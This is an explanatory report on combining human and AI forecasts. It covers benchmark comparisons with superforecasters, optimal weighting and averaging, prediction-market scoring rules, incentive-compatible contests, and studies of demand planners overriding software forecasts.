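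ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest, FutureEval, between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Equally accurate teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

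Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer contest. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so including the weaker bots made the pool much worse.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the July result. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating. They answered different questions from today's AI systems, so the leaderboard adjusts the scores for question difficulty to make them comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

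*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a language-model system on questions that superforecasters had also answered. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a statistical tie. The test took place after the events, so the system's web searches could have found pages that revealed the outcomes. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of the search results did. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results, its score rose by less than 0.001.

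This comparison doesn't address the complaint that the superforecasters worked alone. Good Judgment considers discussion and updating essential, and cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also objects to the questions. One market question, for example, was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, for which there is plenty of data, whereas Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations, for which there is little. Good Judgment adds that some systems may largely be copying market prices.

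*Not So Fast* also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. This one example shows only a small advantage, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of about 0.006, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%.

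Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey respondent's objection that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Chance could explain a narrow lead by a single system. It is a less convincing explanation for the 17 entries that ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary list of dataset questions in July, although three of them came from one developer.

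Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus's professionals had been beating the bots "by a large margin", but they no longer did so in the two 2026 contests. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch argues on the company's behalf that those professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams. He has invited AI companies to a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and says none has accepted.

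de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting company, has also changed his mind about language models. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he wrote that they couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He says a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. When he wrote the 2026 piece, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, though he cautions that such results are no substitute for a strict head-to-head test.

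### When equally accurate forecasters are worth averaging

Averaging two equally accurate forecasters gains nothing if they make the same errors. Suppose the engineer and the algorithm both score 0.15 on rail lines. Averaging their forecasts lowers the score by a quarter of the squared gap between them, so if the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average scores 0.14. If they typically differ by only 4 points, it scores 0.1496, an improvement that would hardly justify paying for both. Equal scores on a leaderboard therefore don't show whether combining people with AI is worthwhile.

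A less accurate forecaster may still be worth including. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when a language model can improve a forecast that an organisation already has. Let *e* be the existing forecast minus the outcome, and *d* the model's forecast minus the existing one. Let *M* be the average of *d* × *e* over many questions, and *A* the average of *d*². Moving the existing forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the model's changes its Brier score by 2λ*M* + λ²*A*. As with the cost forecasts earlier, there is one best weight, here λ = −*M*/*A*, which lowers the score by *M*²/*A*. This weight is positive if *M* is negative, which means that the model's forecast tends to differ from the existing one in the direction of the outcome.

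Suppose the two forecasts typically differ by 20 points, so *A* is 0.04, and *M* is −0.01. The best weight on the model is then 0.25, which lowers the existing forecast's Brier score by 0.0025. Using the model alone (λ = 1) would raise it by 0.02. In general, the less accurate of two forecasters should get some weight if the average squared gap between their forecasts is larger than the difference between their Brier scores.

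### People forecasting with a model's help

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

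| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average) | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136 overall, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. Even the weakest model scored 0.071, so most of these people would probably have done better by submitting a model's forecast unchanged. Ming describes those who adopted the model's answer as matching the model, but their score was nearly twice the models' average. Ming also says that the most successful nine matched or even beat the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's.

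Those nine scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. Among AI users, general reasoning ability did not predict accuracy. But nine people is a small sample, and because they forecast in teams, they may represent only a handful of separate discussions. Ming also did not assign anyone to a way of working, so the study doesn't show that others would improve by copying them.

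Thirty more people used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study. Those who would probably have adopted the model's answers if it had given them did no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. Ming is preparing a larger replication that will also control when people forecast relative to the market price, because a forecaster who answers later may know more.

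### A tournament on new ventures

Averaging did not help in a contest where the best algorithm was much more accurate than the best person. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Language models compared every pair of projects, and the researchers turned the models' choices into rankings. The researchers also obtained one ranking from the pooled choices of 346 managers and one from each of three investors with MBAs.

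The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the ranking by money actually raised, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best investor scored 0.45. Combining the two gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Pooling the two best models gave 0.77, an improvement that could be due to chance.

With equal weights, the combined ranking's score is roughly (0.74 + 0.45)/√(2 + 2*r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 0.67 implies an *r* of about 0.58. The combination would have beaten the model only if *r* had been below about 0.29, so the investor's ranking was too similar to the model's to make up for being less accurate.

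The result doesn't rule out other combinations. Csaszar and colleagues tried only simple averages and votes, and a smaller weight on the investor might have done less harm. The people also saw the same project information as the models, so they had little chance to add private information. The researchers identified the best model only after they knew the outcomes. An organisation choosing a model beforehand could easily have picked a worse one, and averaging several would have offered some protection against that.

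The choice of score also matters. The managers' pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19, lower than the best investor's, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. A fund that could back only five projects would have done better with the managers' ranking.

### Averaging a model with a market or crowd forecast

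A market price pools many people's judgments, so averaging it with a model's forecast is another way to combine people and AI. *AIA Forecaster* reports a test on heavily traded markets, where the system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, which was better than either alone.

The same method failed on ForecastBench's market questions. The system scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097, but their weighted average scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. The system had already seen the price, so averaging it in added little new information. When the system did not see the price, it scored 0.085.

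Tiwari and colleagues tested weaker models on a larger scale. Four language models without web search forecast 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model scored 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after recalibration (lower is better). A weighted pool of the models and the existing forecasts scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The researchers used earlier questions to set separate weights for each source, and kept a source's weights closer to the overall weights when it had few past results.

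The models helped some sources much more than others. They lowered the score by 0.0048 on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform, and by 0.0037 on the market Manifold. On Polymarket the gain was only 0.0004, which could be due to chance. The models' total weight averaged 0.20 on the markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 on those with the most. Larger groups may already have had the information in the models' forecasts, although participation doesn't directly measure accuracy.

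In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar (0.0023), but its interval included zero. The models had also forecast events that were already over. All four had finished training at least a month before the date of each forecast, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that they had access to the outcomes.

Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered cut the benefit of combining the two by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. This agrees with the silicon crowd result and is a reason to collect the two forecasts separately. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first, then has a language model review any large disagreement with the market price. Bastani and colleagues report that this review improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, but they don't compare the review with a plain average of the system's forecast and the market price.

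## Prediction markets and contests between people and algorithms

Traders in a prediction market compete, since each profits by moving the price towards the outcome, but the price is a single pooled forecast.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

In an ordinary betting market, a trader can sell only if somebody else wants to buy. The economist Robin Hanson replaced the other trader with an automatic dealer, funded by a sponsor, that always quotes a price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the dealer as a scoring rule that many forecasters share. Anyone can replace the current forecast with a new one if they agree to pay the previous forecaster the old forecast's score. In return, they receive the new forecast's score.

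In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from *p* to *p′* receives

*b* × ln(*p′*/*p*) if the event happens, and

*b* × ln((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't.

The sponsor chooses *b*, an amount of money. Suppose the engineer has left the price at 60% and the algorithm's operator raises it to 80%. If the line opens on time, the operator gains *b* × ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29*b*. If it opens late, the operator loses 0.69*b*. If *b* is $100, the trade is the same as paying $69 for 98 contracts that each pay $1 if the line opens on time. The price climbs from 60 to 80 cents during the purchase and averages 71 cents.

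The trade therefore makes money on average only if the true chance of an on-time opening is above 71%. The operator can expect to gain about $9 if the chance is 80% and to lose about $10 if it is 60%. A bad trade can make money by luck on one question, but over many questions the rule pays only traders who improve the price. The rule also gives them no reason to exaggerate. An operator who believes the chance is 75% expects to make $4.99 by moving the price to 75% and only $4.25 by moving it to 80%.

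A larger *b* makes the market deeper, meaning the price is harder to move. With *b* at $1,000, the same trade would put $693 at risk. The sponsor's cost doesn't depend on the number of traders, because each trader pays off the previous one. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or $69 with *b* at $100.

According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), honest trading is always best for a trader who cares only about average profit and doesn't plan beyond the current trade. For traders who plan ahead, honest trading is an equilibrium if their private information is independent once the outcome is known. An engineer and an algorithm that use the same construction records may not meet this condition, so one of them might gain by waiting or by first misleading the other.

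Markets are not necessarily more accurate than simpler ways of pooling forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared a market with pooled forecasts from teams in a large competition among people and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. A market using Hanson's rule did beat a conventional market, in which traders had to find someone to trade with.

### Wealth as a weight

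Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, model a market without Hanson's dealer, in which all traders follow the Kelly rule, staking the share of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth. They show that the price then equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose the engineer and the algorithm's operator have $100 each and put the chance of an on-time opening at 60% and 80%. The market price is 70%. The operator stakes a third of their money on an on-time opening, and the engineer stakes a seventh of theirs on a delay. If the line opens on time, the operator ends up with $114 and the engineer with $86, so their weights on the next line are 57% and 43%. Someone who started out thinking the two forecasters were equally likely to have the right probabilities would arrive at the same weights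 using Bayes' rule.

Nobody has to estimate the weights, and the market can't do much worse than its best trader. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure performance by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If two traders start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds the better trader's by at most 0.69, however many questions they trade on.

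Traders' wealth can shift quickly. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a startup founder describes an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. In the Kelly model, a trader who left such winnings in the market would have about 57,000 times as much money behind each forecast as at the start.

Unlike a fixed average, a market can also give a trader more weight on a particular question. Many traders stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that their weight is then their wealth multiplied by that fraction. Suppose the algorithm's operator always stakes half the Kelly amount, while the engineer usually stakes a fifth but stakes all of it after learning of the contractor's bankruptcy. With equal wealth, the engineer's weight rises from 29% to 67%. If the engineer forecasts 5% and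 the algorithm forecasts 80%, the price is 30%, compared with 59% at the engineer's usual weight.

### Markets on whether findings replicate

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested markets in which people and algorithms traded together to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In April 2023, the team ran six online events, one per academic field, each with five markets that stayed open for 12 hours. The team counted 97 researchers as active participants. The 30 findings came from a US defence research programme that had not yet published the results of the repeat studies.

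The researchers trained the algorithmic traders on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it appeared. Each trader represented one past study. It bought contracts only on papers that resembled that study, and always bet that they would have the same replication result. Training kept the profitable traders and added slightly altered copies of them. Human participants received the full papers two days in advance. Both people and algorithms traded one contract at a time under Hanson's rule.

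The team ran markets with only algorithms in all six fields, and also ran markets with only people in economics, sociology and psychology. The table gives results calculated from the closing prices, where a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success.

| Forecast | Right, of 15 findings | Brier score | Right, of all 30 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 9 | 0.244 | – | – |
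| Algorithms only | 8 | 0.262 | 17 | 0.249 |
| Hybrid market | 7 | 0.258 | 16 | 0.246 |
| Average of the people-only and algorithm-only prices | 8 | 0.239 | – | – |

None of these forecasts scored clearly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The plain average of the two separate markets scored slightly better than the hybrid market, but 15 findings are far too few to show that averaging is better. One people-only price is also doubtful, because the paper gives a closing price of 23 cents but lists that market as predicting success. If the true price was 77 cents, the people-only score would be 0.208.

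Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets consistently matched or beat both algorithms alone and people alone. They measured the average gap between price and outcome, which was smaller for hybrid markets than for algorithms alone in four of the six fields. But in psychology, people alone did much better than the hybrid market, with an average gap of 0.378 compared with 0.523. In their review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) object to the word "consistently". They also point out that the algorithm-only markets predicted success for all 30 findings, so beating them is weak evidence for the hybrid.

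The budgets were also unequal. Each algorithmic trader had $500 per market, enough never to run out, while each person had $25, enough to buy about 35 contracts at 70 cents. The researchers adjusted other settings to balance the two sides' influence. Winnings didn't carry over to the next market, so unlike in the Kelly model, wealth couldn't move from worse forecasters to better ones between questions.

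An earlier version suggests that people might also help by prompting algorithms to trade. In *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023), the average gap was 0.497 for hybrid markets and 0.552 for algorithms alone. No algorithm traded in five of the algorithm-only markets. When people joined, algorithms traded in four of those five, probably because human trades changed the price the algorithms were responding to. The sample was again small.

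### Contests for a prize

A contest usually gives a prize or a title to whoever scores best, but the forecast most likely to win is often not the one the forecaster believes.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reports 91% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.172.

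Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating someone else. Such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their true beliefs. This makes good forecasters look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value. Someone who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it, but simply averaging the reports does not.

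Real contestants think this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games built one model of the games and another of his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues object that predicting rivals takes effort away from predicting the event. Ranking also discourages contestants from sharing what they know. If the engineer tells the algorithm's operator about the bankruptcy, both forecasts improve, but the engineer loses an advantage.

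Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is clearly ahead is tempted to do the opposite and move towards the others. Suppose the algorithm correctly estimates that the likelier outcome of every question has a 90% chance, while its rivals have no information and answer 50%. If it reports 90%, it beats them only if more than 70% of the questions go the likelier way. If it reports 70%, that threshold falls to 60%. With enough questions it will almost certainly win either way, but a contest that rewards only winning gives it no reason to report 90%. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters report close to what they believe if each thinks they could win and is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts.

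However, exaggeration can improve an average. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) analyses a contest to guess a quantity, in which each forecaster has both shared and private information. Honest forecasts all include the shared information, so their average gives it too much weight. Contestants exaggerate what only they know, which partly corrects this and makes the average more accurate. A pooling rule that already pushes forecasts away from the middle needs that correction less and works better with honest reports.

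### Prizes that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy unless chance plays a part in picking the winner. They therefore propose a lottery in which, with two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. A better Brier score raises a forecaster's chance by half the difference between the two scores. Under this rule, the forecaster in the example who believes the probability is 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.9% chance by reporting 91%.

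The drawback is that the better forecaster hardly wins more often than the worse one. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy if forecasters treat the questions as unrelated, and with enough questions the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. But if two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.02, the better one wins each lottery only 51% of the time and needs about 6,800 questions for a 95% chance of the prize. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends the method to forecasters who answer a series of questions and plan ahead.

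*WOMAC* (2025) scores forecasters against an estimate of the true probability instead of the outcome. This reduces the role of luck, and with it the incentive to gamble on extreme forecasts. But the estimate comes from the contestants' own predictions, so if many of them are similar algorithms, it could include their shared errors.

### When algorithms copy the price

Language models that are shown a market price sometimes just repeat it. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench and the market prices it had been shown. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Averaging two forecasts that differ by half a percentage point improves the Brier score by about 0.000006 over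 the mean of their separate scores.

Copying does more damage when an organisation mistakes it for independent agreement than it does within the market itself. For example, a market might give an event a 70% chance and an algorithm might repeat that figure. Someone who started from a base rate of 50% and treated the two forecasts as separate evidence would raise the forecast to 84%. Within the market, the Kelly model gives no weight to a trader who accepts the price, because that trader places no bet.

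Comparisons between algorithms and people are also misleading when the algorithm can see the market price. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls such comparisons circular and proposes measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, did this for 527 entries on ForecastBench. On market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This was a hard standard because the forecasters, including the human superforecasters, saw prices that were ten days older.

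ForecastBench also runs some models with and without the price. On a scale where 50 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect, the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that a system copied it. But some systems' output does describe what they used. Good Judgment quotes the system in the Financial Times test as having "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one interest-rate forecast.

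Algorithms can also make a price less informative without copying it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who combine public records with private clues. A better algorithm extracts more information from the records, so a private clue changes its forecast less and its user trades less on the clue. In one example, the precision with which the price revealed private information fell by about 16% after advanced AI entered the market and investors retrained their algorithms.

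The same price became more useful to people who couldn't analyse the records well themselves. In simulated markets with neural networks, wider use of advanced AI made the price 12.4% more valuable to a simple forecasting model and 6.8% less valuable to an advanced one. If real markets behave similarly, an organisation with a good algorithm will gain less from averaging its forecasts with the price.

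### Competition and alertness

A market gives people a reason to look for an algorithm's errors. Suppose the algorithm has left the price at 80% and the engineer, who knows about the bankruptcy, believes 5%. With *b* at $100, the engineer can expect to make about $134 by correcting the price. But the engineer earns nothing by checking a price that turns out to be right. If only one line in 50 has such an error, an engineer who checks them all earns less than $3 per line on average. The reward for checking therefore shrinks as the algorithm improves.

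None of these market and contest studies measured whether competition keeps people more alert to an algorithm's errors. The closest evidence is a survey of the traders in Chakravorti and colleagues' markets. Most said they relied on their own beliefs about the findings, but some looked at price trends before buying. In the hybrid markets, algorithms helped set the prices, so following a trend could mean following the algorithms. A direct test would plant bad trades among the algorithm's and compare how many of its errors people catch when they trade in the market with how many they catch when they only receive its advice.

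## Company forecasts with manual overrides and fixed averages

Companies that make or sell goods have combined software with human judgment for decades. Every week or month, software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales. Employees called demand planners review the forecasts, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and change the ones they think are wrong. A planner may know about a promotion or a price rise that is missing from the software's data. The software's forecast serves as advice, which the planner can override freely. The process also leaves a record of the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales.

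### Overrides in four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, the best-known study of such records. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies as a national retailer and makers of food, medicines and cleaning products, all based in Britain. The overrides improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

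Planners at the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study. The retailer's staff, who had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, changed only 8% to 14%. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

The table shows the manufacturers' errors on the forecasts that planners changed. Each error is the gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales.

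| Direction of override | Number | Mean error: software / final | Median error: software / final | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% / 39.6% | 20.2% / 17.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% / 26.6% | 20.7% / 15.7% | 28% |

Downward overrides lowered the mean error by about 20 percentage points, and upward ones raised it by about 10. Together, they lowered it by 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward overrides, the remaining downward overrides would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points, or about 9 points when averaged over all the forecasts that planners had changed.

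The planners look better when judged by median error. Upward overrides lowered it, so a small number of very bad ones must have caused much of the damage. Measuring error as a percentage of sales also counts against high forecasts more than low ones. A planner who forecasts 300 units when 100 sell has an error of 200%, but one who forecasts 100 when 300 sell has an error of only 67%.

Large overrides were more reliable than small ones. At the manufacturers, the larger half of upward overrides went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. For downward overrides, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners risk a large change only when they have good information, while many small changes merely show that somebody has looked at the forecast. Small changes can do harm in other settings too. Collins (2018), in *Philip Tetlock on messing with the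 algorithm*, quotes Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, on competing in one himself. Tetlock says he would have come second among the superforecasters if he had submitted an algorithm's forecasts unchanged, but his tweaks dropped him to about 35th.

The retailer's upward overrides raised its mean error from 32% to 65%. However, its staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much would sell. If the software forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. The comparison therefore counts a deliberate safety margin as a mistake. Other managers could easily have misread the figures in the same way, because the staff called them forecasts.

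The software was also weak. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate on average than the software's forecasts. Fildes and colleagues found that the companies used methods far from best practice and had not tuned them. Some of the planners' gains may therefore have come from correcting bad forecasts, and would shrink with better software.

Later data are less favourable to planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, though results varied between data sets. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward ones helped most. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to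 irrelevant or less informative cues. In a conference abstract, Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large error in the previous forecast may prompt an override.

### What company records leave out

Planners choose which forecasts to change, so the records show only how well those overrides worked, not what would happen if planners changed more forecasts. Large overrides did well partly because planners reserved them for cases where they had useful information, and telling planners to make bigger changes would not give them more of it.

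The software forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left unchanged had a median error of 13.6%, compared with 22.2% for repeating the previous month's sales, so the planners were mostly right to leave them alone. But the forecasts' mean error was higher, at 60.5% compared with 37.5%, evidently because the planners had missed some very large software errors.

A forecast can also change the sales that researchers use to score it. Suppose customers want 120 loaves and a bakery's software forecasts 100. If the bakery bakes 100, it sells 100 and the forecast looks perfect. If the manager raises the forecast to 130 and the bakery bakes that many, it sells 120 and the recorded error is 10 loaves. The override looks less accurate than the forecast it replaced, even though it brought in 20 more sales. A high forecast can also be partly self-fulfilling if the company responds with more advertising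 or shelf space.

Chakravorti and colleagues describe a field study by Fahse and colleagues in which a bakery business used AI to forecast the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the business threw away less, but it also sold less overall. A company that judged the system by its forecast errors alone would not have noticed the lost sales.

### A randomised experiment in online retail

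Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, dealt with the selection problem by randomly choosing which forecasts people could change. They worked with a multinational maker of consumer goods that sold 1,888 products through a large Chinese online retailer. Its machine-learning system produced forecasts in six steps, including estimating the retailer's share of demand and weighing the manufacturer's forecast against the retailer's.

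The system worked alone on 873 products. Forecasters could intervene at the two main steps for 746 products and at all six steps for 269. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience. Each product stayed in its group for 50 weeks. The table gives the estimated error as a multiple of actual demand, so 1.00 means 100%. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Products and forecast horizon | No intervention | Two steps | All six steps |
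|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Full involvement halved the long-range error on established products but more than doubled both short-range and long-range errors on new ones. The system has the least data on new products, but Revilla and colleagues argue that people need a sales history too, because without one they mistake random movements for patterns, while the system can borrow information from related products. For short-range forecasts of established products, intervention at two steps worked best.

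These results should be replicated before a company bases a policy on them. They come from a single week at the end of a period that finished in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting demand. The group with full involvement would have included only about 70 new products. The long-range measure is also unclear because the paper partly describes it as the ratio of forecast to actual demand, which would make 1 a perfect score instead of 0. Under that reading, full involvement would still look best for established products and worst for new ones.

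The system already had the promotion schedule, so a forecaster who raised a forecast because of a promotion might have counted it twice. This would be less likely with simpler software that used only past sales.

### Half model, half manager

A company can also ask managers for their own forecasts and average these with the software's. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting situations and found that combining model and manager always did better than either alone. One of their examples was catalogue fashion sales. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* reports that an equal average improved on the buyers' predictions in that case.

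Blattberg and Hoch measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. Combining the model's and manager's forecasts raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better single forecast, which implies an increase from about 0.56 to 0.65. These figures come from tests on cases that were not used to fit the combinations. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule that needs no fitting, "50% model + 50% manager".

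The combination worked because the managers' forecasts contained useful information that the models' forecasts did not, perhaps private knowledge of a change in fashion. If two forecasts each have an R² of 0.56 and their correlation with each other is 0.72, their equally weighted average has an R² of 0.65. If their correlation were 0.9, the average would have an R² of only 0.59.

Equal weights were also safer with the simple database models of 1990 than they would be with a strong modern system, which may be much more accurate than the manager. R² can hide a consistent bias. If it is calculated as a squared correlation, always forecasting 20% too high doesn't lower a manager's R², but the company still ends up with too much stock.

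Averaging also requires the manager to forecast without seeing the model's answer. Fildes and colleagues tested the rule on the four companies' records, where planners had already seen the software's forecasts. If the software forecasts 1,000 units and the planner changes this to 1,400, the average is 1,200, which halves the override. In a test on later data, halving the retailer's upward overrides lowered the mean error from 47.7% to 38.5%, but ignoring them would have lowered it to 30.3%. Halving the downward overrides raised the error from 23.6% to 27.8%.

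### Limiting the size of overrides

Another option is to let people change the algorithm's forecasts within limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They told participants that a statistical model was off by 17.5 points on average. When people had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

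People who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately and earned more. Those with the 10-point limit moved the model's forecasts by only 4.7 points on average, whereas the forecasts people made without the model differed from the model's by 18.7 points. In later experiments, the size of the limit did not affect how many people chose the model, and limited adjustment led to better long-term accuracy than unlimited adjustment.

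Letting people adjust a model's forecasts helps because more people then use the model, not because the adjustments make the forecasts more accurate. Suppose the model's average error is 20 points, people forecasting without it average 30, and small adjustments raise the model's error to 21. If 32% of people use the unaltered model, the overall error is 26.8. If 76% use the adjustable one, it falls to 23.2. In a company whose planners already have to start from the software's forecast, allowing adjustments would only increase the error.

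A size limit could also block the most useful overrides, because large changes in the four companies were the most likely to reflect real information. A limit of 10% would have let planners make small tweaks but not halve a forecast after losing a major customer. Fildes and colleagues also tested a ban on the smaller half of overrides. The ban did not reliably improve accuracy, though it would have saved time.

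### Asking only for what the software lacks

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking planners how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for information it does not use, rather than asking them for a complete forecast. They call this a private information adjustment. They prove that it leads to more accurate predictions than a complete forecast if people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers support this.

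Like the engineer's cost forecasts earlier, a planner's complete forecast includes mistakes in reading data the software already has. Suppose private information shifts demand with a standard deviation of 100 units. Planners misjudge its effect by 50 units and, when they make a complete forecast, misread the sales history by another 100. If these errors are independent and the company gives each answer the best possible weight, the remaining error is 100 units without the planner, about 75 with the planner's complete forecast, and about 45 with only the planner's adjustment.

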